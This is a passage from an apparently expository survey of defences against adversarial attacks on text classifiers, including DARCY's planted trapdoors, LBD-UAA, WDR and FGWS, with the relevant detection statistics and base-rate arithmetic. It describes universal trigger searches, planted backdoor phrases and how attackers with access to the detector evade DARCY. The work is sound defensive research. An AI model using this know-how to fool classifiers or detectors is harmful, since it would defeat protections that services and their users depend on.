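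Training a classifier on triggers only partly restores its accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which also aims for natural phrases, triggers reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy to between 4% and 12%. Retraining on them raised accuracy from 12% to 48%.

An attacker can make a trigger more fluent, but still has to find it by following the classifier's loss. DARCY interferes with that search.

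### How DARCY sets its traps

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that defenders set up so that intruders attack it and reveal themselves. DARCY's decoys are trapdoors, words that the defender plants in the classifier during training so that a search for triggers will find them.

DARCY first chooses its trapdoor words using three criteria, which Le and colleagues call fidelity, robustness and class-awareness. Fidelity means that a trapdoor should not conflict with the label it protects. If "awful" were a trapdoor for "positive", the classifier would have to unlearn a correct association and would probably become less accurate. DARCY therefore favors words that already push the classifier's output away from the other labels. Robustness means planting several trapdoors for each label, so that an attacker who avoids one may run into another. Class-awareness means that trapdoors for the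 same label should have similar word vectors and those for different labels dissimilar ones, since it would be hard for the classifier to learn opposite labels for two similar words.

The next step plants the words. To protect label $L$ with trapdoor $s$, DARCY takes training texts that have some other label, adds $s$ and relabels them as $L$:

$$D_{\text{trap}} = \{ (x \oplus s, \, L) : (x, y) \in D, \; y \neq L \}$$

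The symbol $\oplus$ stands for adding the trapdoor to the text. The classifier then trains on the original data $D$ and the new examples together, and a weight $\gamma$ controls how much the new ones count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(D) + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{trap}})$$

Finally, DARCY trains a second network, the detector, on the output of the classifier's last layer to separate texts with a trapdoor from texts without one. The detector can also catch a trigger whose words differ from the trapdoor if the trigger has much the same effect on the last layer.

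Le and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the phrase "queen gambit". To protect the label "positive", DARCY appends the phrase to negative reviews and labels the results positive. After training, the classifier treats "queen gambit" as very strong evidence of a positive review. An attacker trying to make negative reviews look positive will find that the loss falls fastest in the direction of this phrase, or of words that act like it. The attacker therefore uses those words, and the detector recognises the pattern they produce.

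The defender has deliberately made the classifier easier to fool, and relies on the detector to catch anyone who exploits this. An attacker can do the same thing by planting a secret phrase in a model before releasing it to the public, which is called a backdoor. A negative review that happened to contain "queen gambit" would probably raise a false alarm, and the classifier would probably label it positive. Such reviews must be rare, because the classifier's F1 on clean text stayed within one percentage point of its original value. DARCY's larger practical drawback is that it requires retraining the classifier, whereas FGWS and DISP do not.

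### DARCY against better-informed attackers

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets against six types of attacker, who differ in what they know and how carefully they search. The least informed attacker runs the ordinary search and does not know that the classifier contains trapdoors. DARCY caught up to 99% of these attacks, with a false positive rate below 2% in most cases.

Another attacker also doesn't know about the trapdoors but skips the most obvious triggers. For BERT on SST-2, DARCY's recall against this attacker was 1.6% with one trapdoor per label and 89.4% with five. A single trapdoor creates one very attractive phrase, and an attacker who skips it is searching an otherwise ordinary model. With five trapdoors, the next phrase the attacker finds is probably a trap too.

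The number of trapdoors mattered just as much against an adaptive attacker, who knows that the classifier contains trapdoors but has no access to the detector. Recall was close to zero with one trapdoor per label and above 98% with ten or more. It is encouraging that DARCY can still detect attacks by someone who knows about the defence, but results for a single trapdoor are weak evidence about its security.

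DARCY's recall fell sharply when the attacker could access the detector as well as the classifier, and adding more trapdoors only partly helped. This is a serious limitation for anyone who publishes a protected model together with its detector. Peng, He and colleagues later found triggers that DARCY often missed (*Bypassing DARCY Defense*, 2024).

One comparison detector flags texts on which the classifier is unusually uncertain. Another uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how other texts are distributed around the input inside the network. A third uses a sentence encoder to check how much the meaning shifts when suspect words are removed, and a fourth looks for misspellings. The uncertainty and LID detectors did little better than guessing.

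The strongest competitor, Self Attack, runs the trigger search on its own classifier and trains a detector on the triggers it finds. Against the least informed attacker, it came close to DARCY on most datasets, but its AUC on SST-2 was only about 75%. Le and colleagues explain that SST-2 contains too many quirks for Self Attack to find them all. DARCY has less need to find them all because its trapdoors are stronger than the triggers already in the data.

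Le and colleagues also tested a more practical case, a CNN that distinguishes real news from fake with 75% accuracy. Adding three tokens to the end of an article reduced its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. Readers in a user study found the altered articles only slightly less readable. The tokens are easy to overlook at the end of a long article, so human moderators would probably miss many of them. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of the attacks.

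### Measuring the effect of each token

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information*, object that retraining makes DARCY unsuitable for many real systems. Their detector, LBD-UAA, leaves the classifier as it is. It removes each token from the text in turn, passes the rest to the classifier and uses the output to calculate a loss value $v_i$ for the missing token. It raises an alarm if these values are too far apart:

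$$\max_i v_i - \min_i v_i > \alpha$$

Chen and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to 1.6 and chose 1.2. The idea is that the tokens of an ordinary text have similar values, whereas a trigger's few tokens outweigh all the others and have unusually low values. In one example, the trigger "ransacked sorriest garbage" precedes a film review. Its three words have values of 1.9, 3.7 and 3.5, compared with 5.0 for "lovely", from the review, and 7.1 for "by".

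The table gives the average recall and false positive rate (FPR), in percent, that Chen and colleagues report across the classes of each dataset.

| Detector | SST-2 recall | SST-2 FPR | MR recall | MR FPR | AG News recall | AG News FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 51.8 | 47.3 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 47.7 | 51.5 |
| LID | 41.3 | 41.3 | 50.6 | 44.1 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| Sentence encoder | 68.7 | 51.3 | 77.7 | 46.1 | 86.9 | 29.6 |
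| DARCY | 89.4 | 3.2 | 87.6 | 2.9 | 99.8 | 9.3 |
| LBD-UAA | 99.5 | 28.6 | 96.2 | 16.8 | 99.6 | 6.8 |

LBD-UAA catches more attacks than DARCY on the two sets of film reviews, but it also raises many more false alarms. In a short sentence, one ordinary word can easily decide the label, and its value then stands out just as a trigger's would. An additional limit on the lowest value roughly halved the false alarms on these datasets, with little loss of recall.

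The DARCY and LBD-UAA results are not directly comparable. The 89.4% for SST-2 is DARCY's result for BERT against the attacker who avoids obvious triggers, and the other DARCY figures match the same set of experiments. Chen and colleagues tested LBD-UAA on an LSTM with the ordinary trigger search, which is an easier test. Many of their triggers also contain words that express sentiment, such as "garbage" for positive reviews and "deeply compassionately smoothly" for negative ones. Wallace and colleagues had barred such words. These words should strongly affect the classifier and so be easier to detect. They also make the correct label less certain, since a reader could take "sorriest garbage" to be the reviewer's verdict.

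LBD-UAA also detects attacks that don't use triggers. On AG News, it caught an average of 93.9% of PWWS attacks with a false positive rate of 5.8%. All these tests used clean texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they did not measure how often LBD-UAA raises an alarm on clean texts that the classifier mislabels.

### Deleting the trigger to recover the label

DARCY filters out suspect texts but does not relabel them. Recovering the correct label should be easier here than with word substitutions, because a trigger adds words without replacing any. Deleting exactly those words leaves the original text, and the classifier should then be as accurate as it is on clean text. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the DARCY experiments do not test it.

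The difficulty is finding the trigger. DARCY's detector works on the last layer's output for the whole text, so its alarm does not show which words caused it. LBD-UAA calculates a value for every token, and in the example above the three trigger words have the lowest values shown. Chen and colleagues observe that the values show where the trigger is in some texts, but leave restoring those texts to future work.

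A defender could also try to manage without the position. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, agree that hiding only the trigger's words would eliminate the attack, and they examine what happens when the defender hides words at random. The classifier labels many randomly masked copies of the text, and the majority label wins. This produces a label for every text and needs no alarm. Suppose each copy hides any given word with probability $p$, and that even one visible word of the trigger is enough for the attack to succeed. For a trigger of $r$ words, most copies will be free of it only if

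$$p^r > 0.5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \sqrt[r]{0.5}$$

For two words, $p$ must exceed 0.71, and for three, 0.79. Few reviews are still intelligible with four-fifths of their words missing. When Lou and colleagues raised the masked share from 30% to 80%, the attack's success rate fell by only about 6 points from roughly 96%, while accuracy fell by about 35 points. Their method searches for prompts that help a language model handle heavily masked text, then combines the predictions from several prompts by vote. It reduced the attack's success by about 35% compared with earlier work.

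Selectively deleting words has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues cite a test from the DARCY experiments on the CNN, in which a sentence encoder picked out suspicious words and removed them. This raised accuracy from almost zero to only about 30%, worse than guessing between two labels.

Xu and colleagues had much more success with a filter that deletes a word if removing it makes the text more predictable to GPT-2. They tried three five-token triggers on every text and counted the attack as successful if any of the three flipped a correct label. The filter reduced the success rate from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST-2, and from 51.1% to 17.9% on a set of tweets classified for hate speech. These results suggest that deletion can restore the label, at least for clumsy triggers made of web-page fragments.

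Because the filter runs on every text, it also deletes useful words from clean ones. Accuracy on clean text fell by 2.5 points on SST-2 and 5.0 points on the tweets. As in ADFAR, an alarm could limit this damage by restricting the filter to flagged texts, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. The filter was far less effective against backdoors, which still succeeded 79.7% of the time on SST-2.

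More fluent triggers are harder to filter out. *LinkPrompt* (2024) introduces triggers whose words fit together naturally and tests them against a similar filter, which removes a word if doing so changes the text's predictability by more than a set amount. The filter was generally less effective against these triggers than against Xu and colleagues' triggers. It also lowered accuracy on clean text by about 10 points on SST-2 and 16 on the hate-speech data. Some of the weaker triggers succeeded more often after filtering, presumably because the filter had deleted words that the classifier needed and left the trigger in place.

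## Detection by logits, 2022

LBD-UAA, which removes each token from a text in turn, resembles word-level differential reaction (WDR), an older detector for word-substitution attacks that Mosca and colleagues presented in 2022. WDR also removes one word at a time and records how the victim classifier's output changes. A second, trained classifier then decides whether the changes look like the result of an attack. WDR does not use word frequencies, so it may also catch substitutes that are too common for FGWS to detect.

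### Forerunners in image classification

Researchers had already used logits to detect adversarial images, in which an attacker has changed the pixels too slightly for most people to notice. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, trained a small neural network to predict from an image classifier's logits whether its label was correct. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they omit the logits' overall level, which can help detect an attack. The highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified handwritten digits, but 3.4 to 10.8 for three kinds of adversarial image. But *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports that a common attack on photographs usually raised the mean logit.

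Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also changed the input, adding random noise to an image many times and recording how the logits moved. The logits of an adversarial image tended to move towards the true class, while those of an ordinary image moved in no particular direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this test caught 99.1% of the attacks on one network and raised false alarms on 0.2% of the clean images. The noise seldom gave the true class the highest logit, so Roth and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the true class from how the logits moved. This raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

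Aigrain and Detyniecki suggested trying their approach on language. There is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word, so WDR removes the word instead.

### How WDR scores a word

Let $y^*$ be the class that the victim classifier predicts for the text $x$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the same text with a token for "unknown word" in place of its $i$-th word. If $z_c(x_{-i})$ is the logit that the classifier gives to class $c$ for the changed text, the score of the missing word is

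$$\text{WDR}_i = z_{y^*}(x_{-i}) - \max_{c \neq y^*} z_c(x_{-i})$$

The score is the logit of the originally predicted class minus the highest logit among the other classes, computed after the word is removed. A negative score means that removing the word changes the prediction.

The table shows the scores Mosca and colleagues report for the hostile film review described at the start, in which the attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly".

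| Review | Word removed | Logit for "negative" | Logit for "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 3.44 | −3.46 | 6.89 |
| Original | worst | 1.68 | −1.75 | 3.43 |
| Original | sick | 3.34 | −3.42 | 6.76 |
| Original | absolutely | 3.40 | −3.45 | 6.86 |
| Original | realized | 3.41 | −3.47 | 6.89 |
| Altered | none | −1.85 | 2.17 | 4.02 |
| Altered | tough | 2.14 | −1.50 | −3.64 |
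| Altered | silly | 1.38 | −1.37 | −2.75 |
| Altered | absolutely | −0.31 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Altered | realized | −1.07 | 1.36 | 2.43 |

The classifier labels the original review negative, so the review's scores are the logit for "negative" minus the logit for "positive". "Worst" is the most influential word shown, but without it the review is still clearly negative, with a score of 3.43. The altered review is labelled positive, so its scores are the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". Without "tough", those logits are −1.50 and 2.14, so the score is −3.64 and the label changes back to negative. Removing "silly" also changes the label back, even though "tough" is still there.

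Removing a single substitute can be enough because the attack programs stop as soon as the label flips, so they often make only just enough substitutions to fool the classifier.

Ordinary words matter more in the altered review too. Removing "absolutely" lowers the altered review's score by 3.23, but the original's by only 0.03. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) found a similar effect inside two other language models. Hiding a word, even one picked at random, moved the vector representing the whole text about 1.9 times as far in adversarial texts as in clean ones.

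Although Mosca and colleagues call their measure logit-based, it does not use the overall level of the logits. Subtracting one logit from another cancels the level, and the difference can be calculated from the probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

WDR can therefore protect a classifier that returns only probabilities, as long as the classifier doesn't round them too heavily. Unlike some later detectors, WDR cannot work with a classifier that returns only a label.

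### From scores to an alarm

A long review produces hundreds of scores, and the altered words can be anywhere in it. If the scores stayed in the order of the text, the detector would have to learn what an attack looks like at every position. Mosca and colleagues explain in their conference slides that they sort the scores in ascending order so that the same pattern appears whichever words the attacker replaced. They also pad shorter lists with zeros, because texts differ in length and the detector needs a fixed number of inputs.

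To train the detector, they ran PWWS against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on IMDb reviews. They calculated the scores for 1,500 original reviews and 1,500 adversarial ones, and trained a classifier to tell from a review's scores which kind it was. Six types of classifier achieved an F1 between 90.4% and 92.4%, so the choice hardly matters. They chose the best, XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another, each meant to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Theirs has 29 trees, and each makes at most three comparisons, one of which might be whether the lowest score is below zero.

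Mosca and colleagues then used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, to examine which scores the trees relied on. The first three scores in the list had the most influence, and negative values made an alarm more likely. They had expected this pattern if a few replaced words were responsible for the wrong label.

The size of the detector's input does not depend on the number of classes. A classifier with ten classes returns ten logits for each shortened text, but WDR keeps only the difference between one class's logit and the highest of the others, so there is one number per word. A detector trained on film reviews with two labels can therefore run unchanged on news items with four.

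By contrast, a related detector from the same group at the Technical University of Munich uses the victim classifier's SHAP values as input. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*. They cut or pad every text to 100 words and calculate one SHAP value per word for each class, so the detector receives 200 numbers for a film review and 400 for an AG News item. Its best F1 against the PWWS attack was 96% on IMDb and 77% on SST-2.

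### Transfer to other classifiers, texts and attacks

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so a detector should also work in settings it was not trained on. Mosca and colleagues trained WDR once, on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT on IMDb, and tested it in 13 other settings without retraining. They tuned the frequency threshold of FGWS in the same training setting and kept it fixed for the other tests. The WDR results are averages over 30 random splits of the training data. "Genetic" is an improved version of the genetic attack. All results are percentages.

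| Classifier | Texts | Attack | F1 of WDR | F1 of FGWS | Recall of WDR | Recall of FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS (training setting) | 92.1 | 89.5 | 94.2 | 82.7 |
| LSTM | IMDb | PWWS | 84.1 | 80.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 |
| CNN | IMDb | PWWS | 84.3 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 79.6 |
| BERT | IMDb | PWWS | 92.4 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 82.7 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 89.5 | 96.1 | 84.6 |
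| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 | 78.9 | 85.1 | 67.8 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 86.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | Genetic | 88.5 | 83.8 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 65.6 | 96.3 | 50.2 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | Genetic | 70.4 | 68.1 | 90.2 | 55.2 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 | 29.4 | 82.2 | 18.5 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | BAE | 81.0 | 55.8 | 95.4 | 44.0 |
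| BERT | Yelp | PWWS | 89.4 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| BERT | Yelp | TextFooler | 95.9 | 90.5 | 97.5 | 84.2 |

The detector did better on AG News than on the reviews it was trained on, although AG News has twice as many classes. It also caught TextFooler more easily than PWWS, the attack used in training. On their poster for *This Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) report an average F1 of 84.9% and an average recall of 91.6% across the 13 unfamiliar settings.

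They repeated the experiment with a detector trained on 2,400 texts from AG News. It reached an F1 of 91.4% on IMDb under PWWS, less than a point below the detector trained on IMDb itself. Across both experiments, WDR's F1 was on average 9 points higher than FGWS's, and FGWS scored higher in only five of 28 comparisons.

Most of that average comes from BAE. In the six comparisons that use BAE, WDR leads by 30 points on average. In the other 22 it leads by about 3, and in the 14 of those that use PWWS, by less than 1. WDR's main advantage over FGWS is therefore in detecting text whose substitutes were chosen to fit the context. This may be partly because such substitutes need not be synonyms of the original word, so looking up their synonyms, as FGWS does, will often not find it.

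*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in FGWS. For attacks against BERT on IMDb, FGWS had an AUC of 90.8% on PWWS but only 70.9% on BAE.

FGWS still led on Yelp under PWWS, with an F1 of 91.2%. The two WDR detectors scored 89.4% and 86.2%, and the lower-scoring one, trained on AG News, caught only 77.2% of the attacks. Mosca and colleagues do not explain this result. Yelp alone cannot be the cause, because both WDR detectors scored above 95% on it under TextFooler. One possible reason is that FGWS and PWWS both draw on WordNet.

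### Short texts and false alarms

The results are weakest on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of mostly single-sentence film reviews. Recall is still 85.1% under PWWS, but F1 is only 74.1%, which implies false alarms on more than a third of the clean reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may contain only a few words that matter. If the word "dull" carries a reviewer's whole opinion, removing it can flip the label just as removing a substitute would.

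Training on short reviews does not solve the problem. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) trained a separate WDR detector for each dataset and tested it on PWWS attacks. Its accuracy at telling original from attacked Rotten Tomatoes reviews ranged from 55.5% to 77.1% across four victim classifiers, compared with 81.8% to 83.7% for FGWS. FGWS also beat WDR by 0.5 to 2.3 points for all three classifiers tested on IMDb, where Mosca and colleagues had found WDR better for most classifiers. WDR was ahead on AG News, so neither detector is clearly better against PWWS.

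The F1 scores in the main comparison may also overstate WDR's lead over FGWS. Mosca and colleagues call their main measure the average F1, and their figures for different thresholds are consistent only if F1 is averaged over the adversarial and clean classes. The FGWS scores appear to be ordinary F1 for the adversarial class alone. On Rotten Tomatoes under BAE, for example, FGWS has an F1 of 29.4% and a recall of 18.5%. If that F1 were an average over both classes, FGWS would have to raise false alarms on well over half of the clean texts. If the two methods' scores do differ in this way, the averaged F1 of FGWS on IMDb under BAE would be about 72% instead of 65.6%, still far below WDR's 88.0%.

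WDR's higher recall also comes with more false alarms. In that same test, its scores imply false alarms on at least a fifth of the clean reviews, compared with about 3% for FGWS. WDR's recall is therefore higher, at 96.3% against 50.2%, partly because it raises an alarm more readily. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because AUC covers all thresholds, and Zhu and colleagues measured an AUC of 95% to 98% for WDR in every test they ran, including those with BAE.

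XGBoost returns a probability that a text is adversarial, and WDR raises an alarm above 50% by default. Mosca and colleagues tried lower thresholds in the training setting.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95.2 | 10.5 | 92.4 |
| 0.40 | 96.4 | 12.5 | 92.0 |
| 0.30 | 97.6 | 14.1 | 91.8 |
| 0.15 | 98.4 | 17.7 | 90.3 |

They recommend considering a low threshold where a missed attack would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. F1 falls by only two points, but it was measured on a test set that is half adversarial. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are adversarial. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.15 would then catch about three more attacks and raise about 710 more false alarms. The rarer attacks are, the more false alarms there are for each extra attack caught, so the recommendation depends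 almost entirely on how little harm false alarms do.

### Costs and untested attacks

WDR runs the victim classifier once on the full text and once more for every word. The median IMDb review in Zhu and colleagues' data has 161 words, so WDR needs 162 runs. FGWS needs two runs for a text of any length. WDR's runs do not depend on one another, so a service can process them in parallel, but this does not reduce the total computation. Even for short news items, Zhu and colleagues needed 384 seconds to check 2,444 texts with WDR, compared with 9 seconds to classify them without it.

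The other drawback is that the defender has to run an attack program to produce adversarial sentences for training, over a thousand in these experiments. FGWS needs some too, but only to choose its frequency threshold. The transfer results make this less of a burden, because one trained detector can serve several classifiers. Tuck and Verma object that detectors that read a classifier's output, including WDR, often overfit to particular attacks, but they did not run WDR to check. In Mosca and colleagues' tests, recall stayed high for unfamiliar attacks, and performance fell mainly because of false alarms.

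Mosca and colleagues did not test attacks that change letters. They expected the idea to apply to some extent, since a misspelling that flips the label must also strongly influence the output. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) later used WDR against such attacks and describes it as suitable for them. It gives no results on these attacks for FGWS, which could not find synonyms for some of the misspelled words.

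Mosca and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could keep replacing words after the label has flipped, until removing any one word no longer restores the original label. They foresaw attacks that do not depend on a few words and made tests against informed attackers a priority for later work. There is some reason for concern, because the image detector of Roth and colleagues did worse when the attacker took its added noise into account. Its detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, and accuracy after correction fell from 92.7% to 56.0%. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), other researchers later exposed further flaws in that detector using attacks designed against it.

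### The candidate label

A negative score marks a word as suspicious. It also means that the classifier predicts a different class without that word, and that class is a candidate for the correct label. In the film review, removing "tough" yields the label "negative", which is correct. The defender has already run the classifier on the shortened text, so finding the candidate takes no extra computation.

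The WDR score records how far the predicted class is ahead of or behind its rival, but not which class the rival is. With two classes, the rival can only be the other one, but with the four topics of AG News, removing one word might turn "sports" into "business" and removing another might turn it into "world". A defender would have to store the winning class for each removed word and choose among them, for instance by taking the one with the most negative score. Mosca and colleagues do not propose such a rule.

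Some alarms may come without a candidate, because the trees combine several scores and could flag a text in which every score is low but none is negative. A clean review can also have a negative score when its correct label depends on one word, and the candidate would then be wrong. This is probably most common in short texts, such as those from Rotten Tomatoes.

Mosca and colleagues write that removing the altered words recovers the original class. They illustrate this with the film review and use it to explain why recall stays high on Rotten Tomatoes. They report F1, precision and recall for detecting attacks, but not how often the recovered class is correct. Roth and colleagues had reported restored accuracy for images three years earlier, and Mozes and colleagues had reported it for FGWS.

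## What an alarm says about the correct label

In 2023, Shen and colleagues criticized FGWS, DARCY and WDR because a detector may identify an adversarial sentence but the classifier still cannot label it correctly. Their own system, TextShield, adds a corrector to recover the label. The criticism fits DARCY and WDR, but it doesn't quite fit FGWS, for which Mozes and colleagues had reported restored accuracy from the start. Shen and colleagues also overlook a case in which a correct alarm is enough to recover the label.

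### Swapping the label after an alarm

A successful attack, by definition, turns a right label into a wrong one. Suppose a classifier with two labels, positive and negative, labels a film review negative, and a detector correctly flags the review as a successful attack. The review must then be positive. A defender could recover labels by swapping them after every alarm, a procedure called the flip rule below.

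With $k$ classes, a correct alarm rules out the predicted label and leaves $k-1$ others. AG News has four topics, so three remain, and a random guess among them is right a third of the time. Yahoo! Answers has ten classes, so nine remain. Shen and colleagues' objection therefore applies fully to these datasets but only partly to film reviews.

The following calculation uses Mozes and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa on IMDb under PWWS, though they did not test the flip rule themselves. FGWS caught 76.4% of the successful attacks, and the flip rule would restore the original label of each of those reviews. The damage comes from false alarms, because FGWS also flagged 9.3% of the clean reviews, and RoBERTa labels 93.4% of clean reviews correctly. If false alarms are equally likely whether the label is right or wrong, 1,000 clean reviews divide up like this.

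| RoBERTa's label | False alarm, label swapped | No alarm, label kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87 | 847 | 934 |
| Wrong | 6 | 60 | 66 |

Afterwards, 847 + 6 = 853 reviews have the right label, so accuracy on clean text falls from 93.4% to about 85.3%. By the same calculation, accuracy on clean SST-2 text falls from 94.9% to 84.7%, but the procedure recovers 65.6% of the labels that PWWS had flipped.

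The assumption that false alarms are independent of errors may be too pessimistic. A classifier is probably less sure of the reviews it mislabels, so replacing a few words in them could more easily set off an alarm. The flip rule would raise accuracy to 97.3% if FGWS flagged all 66 mislabelled reviews, and lower it to 84.1% if FGWS flagged none of them. To keep accuracy unchanged, FGWS would have to flag about 70% of the mislabelled reviews, which is a high rate for a detector built for a different purpose.

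Flipping the labels of flagged texts helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. With the figures above, successful attacks would have to make up nearly 10% of all incoming reviews before the flip rule raised overall accuracy. The repair step in FGWS is much safer for clean text. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on clean IMDb reviews by 0.2 points, because the classifier labels the repaired review and usually gives it the same label as the original.

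### Failed attacks

The flip rule also assumes that the attack worked. PWWS often failed against RoBERTa, which still labelled 41.0% of the IMDb reviews correctly after the attack. Out of 1,000 reviews, the attack flipped the label of about 524 and failed on 410, and RoBERTa had already mislabelled the other 66. The flip rule would correct 400 of the 524. It would also mislabel any of the 410 that FGWS flags, but Mozes and colleagues count only successful attacks in their recall, so we can't tell from it how many that would be.

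If FGWS flags failed attacks as rarely as it flags clean reviews, the flip rule would raise accuracy on the attacked reviews to about 78%, slightly above the 75.4% that FGWS reaches with its replacement words. If it flags failed attacks as often as it flags successful ones, accuracy would be only about 50%.

The higher figure is more plausible, because FGWS raises an alarm only if its replacements make the predicted label less probable. When an attack fails, the predicted label is still correct, and undoing the substitutions should make the classifier more confident in it, so FGWS should not raise an alarm.

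The flip rule would do much worse with a detector that flagged any tampering, including failed attacks that left the label correct. At the attacks' success rates against BERT on IMDb, flipping the label of every altered review would correct 64 of every 100 labels under BAE and make the other 36 wrong. Under the stricter version of TextFooler, it would correct 11 and make 89 wrong.

The detector of Yoo and colleagues has trouble spotting failed attacks, which helps label recovery because the texts it misses keep their correct labels. But Rusert found in 2025 that an attacker can deliberately make detectors flag texts that the classifier labels correctly, and the flip rule would give every such text the wrong label.

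### When attacks are rare

In ordinary traffic, attacks are probably much rarer than in the balanced test sets, and most alarms may then be false even if the detector is good. Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right, the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1% of 10,000 texts are adversarial, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 clean texts. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the proportion of adversarial texts and the false positive rate, with recall kept at 90%.

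| Share of texts that are adversarial | Alarms that are right, 10% false positives | Alarms that are right, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% helps as much as a tenfold rise in the share of attacks, but it usually lowers recall. Mozes and colleagues report results for FGWS under strict false-positive limits, and at the low end it catches about a third of the attacks on IMDb. At that recall, if the false-positive rate were 1% and 1% of the texts were attacks, a quarter of the alarms would be right.

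Yoo and colleagues saw this effect in their data. In one test on IMDb, they set the mix of reviews according to the stricter TextFooler's low success rate, which gave roughly nine clean reviews for each adversarial one. Their detector still caught 98.8% of the attacks, as it had in the balanced test, and its AUC hardly changed. But its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, which at that recall means the share of alarms that were correct fell from about 91% to 59%.

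If the classifier in the example with 1% attacks is as accurate as RoBERTa on IMDb, it mislabels about 65 of the 990 falsely flagged texts. Adding the 90 attacks, all assumed successful, gives about 155 wrong labels among 1,080 flagged texts. About six out of seven flagged texts already have the right label, so the flip rule would correct about 155 labels and make the other 925 wrong.

### Rejecting or reviewing flagged texts

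Some uses of an alarm don't require the correct label. A company that analyses reviews in bulk can discard the flagged ones, as Yoo and colleagues recommend. It can do this whether or not the attack succeeded, and however many classes there are.

Discarding every flagged review also discards genuine ones. In the example above, the company would lose 990 genuine reviews to remove 90 adversarial ones. This could bias an average, because the false alarms probably aren't random. FGWS can only flag reviews that contain rare words with more common substitutes, so it may flag more reviews by people with an unusual vocabulary. On a service that publishes what people write, each false alarm would also block somebody's post.

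The alternative is to ask a person. Rusert describes a website that runs a detector on the posts its classifier has accepted and sends the flagged ones to a human moderator. If 1% of posts were attacks, the moderator would read twelve posts for every attack found. Human readers also make mistakes.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about reviews of at most 50 words. Nine attack programs had altered some of the reviews to fool DistilBERT. Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial reviews and 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 65.5% of the reviews altered by PWWS. FGWS catches almost the same share on the short sentences of SST-2, but the participants raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

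Suppose such readers looked at the 1,080 flagged texts and their suspicions did not depend on what had set off the detector. They would suspect about 54 of the 90 adversarial texts and 212 of the 990 clean ones. About four out of five of the texts they suspected would be clean.

Asking readers for the label instead of a verdict on tampering is not much better. The participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the adversarial ones. At these rates, if they relabelled all 1,080 flagged texts, they would correctly label about 65 of the 90 adversarial texts, all of which the classifier got wrong. But they would correctly label only 879 of the clean texts, compared with 925 for the classifier. The net gain would be about 19 correct labels for 1,080 readings. Trained moderators would presumably do better than volunteers, and the 925 is based on RoBERTa's accuracy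 on longer reviews, so the exact gain means little. But human review is clearly an inefficient way to recover labels when most alarms are false.

### How a robust detector yields a classifier

So far the defender has used only the alarm for the text that arrived. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a defender who can also run the detector on similar inputs can recover the correct label, for any number of classes. The proof requires a detector that withstands every attack up to a certain size, and tests on a few attack programs fall far short of establishing that.

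Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one function $f$, which either returns a label or rejects the input, written $\bot$. Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs. The function is robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for all } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

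A classifier with a detector must accept the clean input and label it correctly, and it must either reject each altered version or label that version correctly. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

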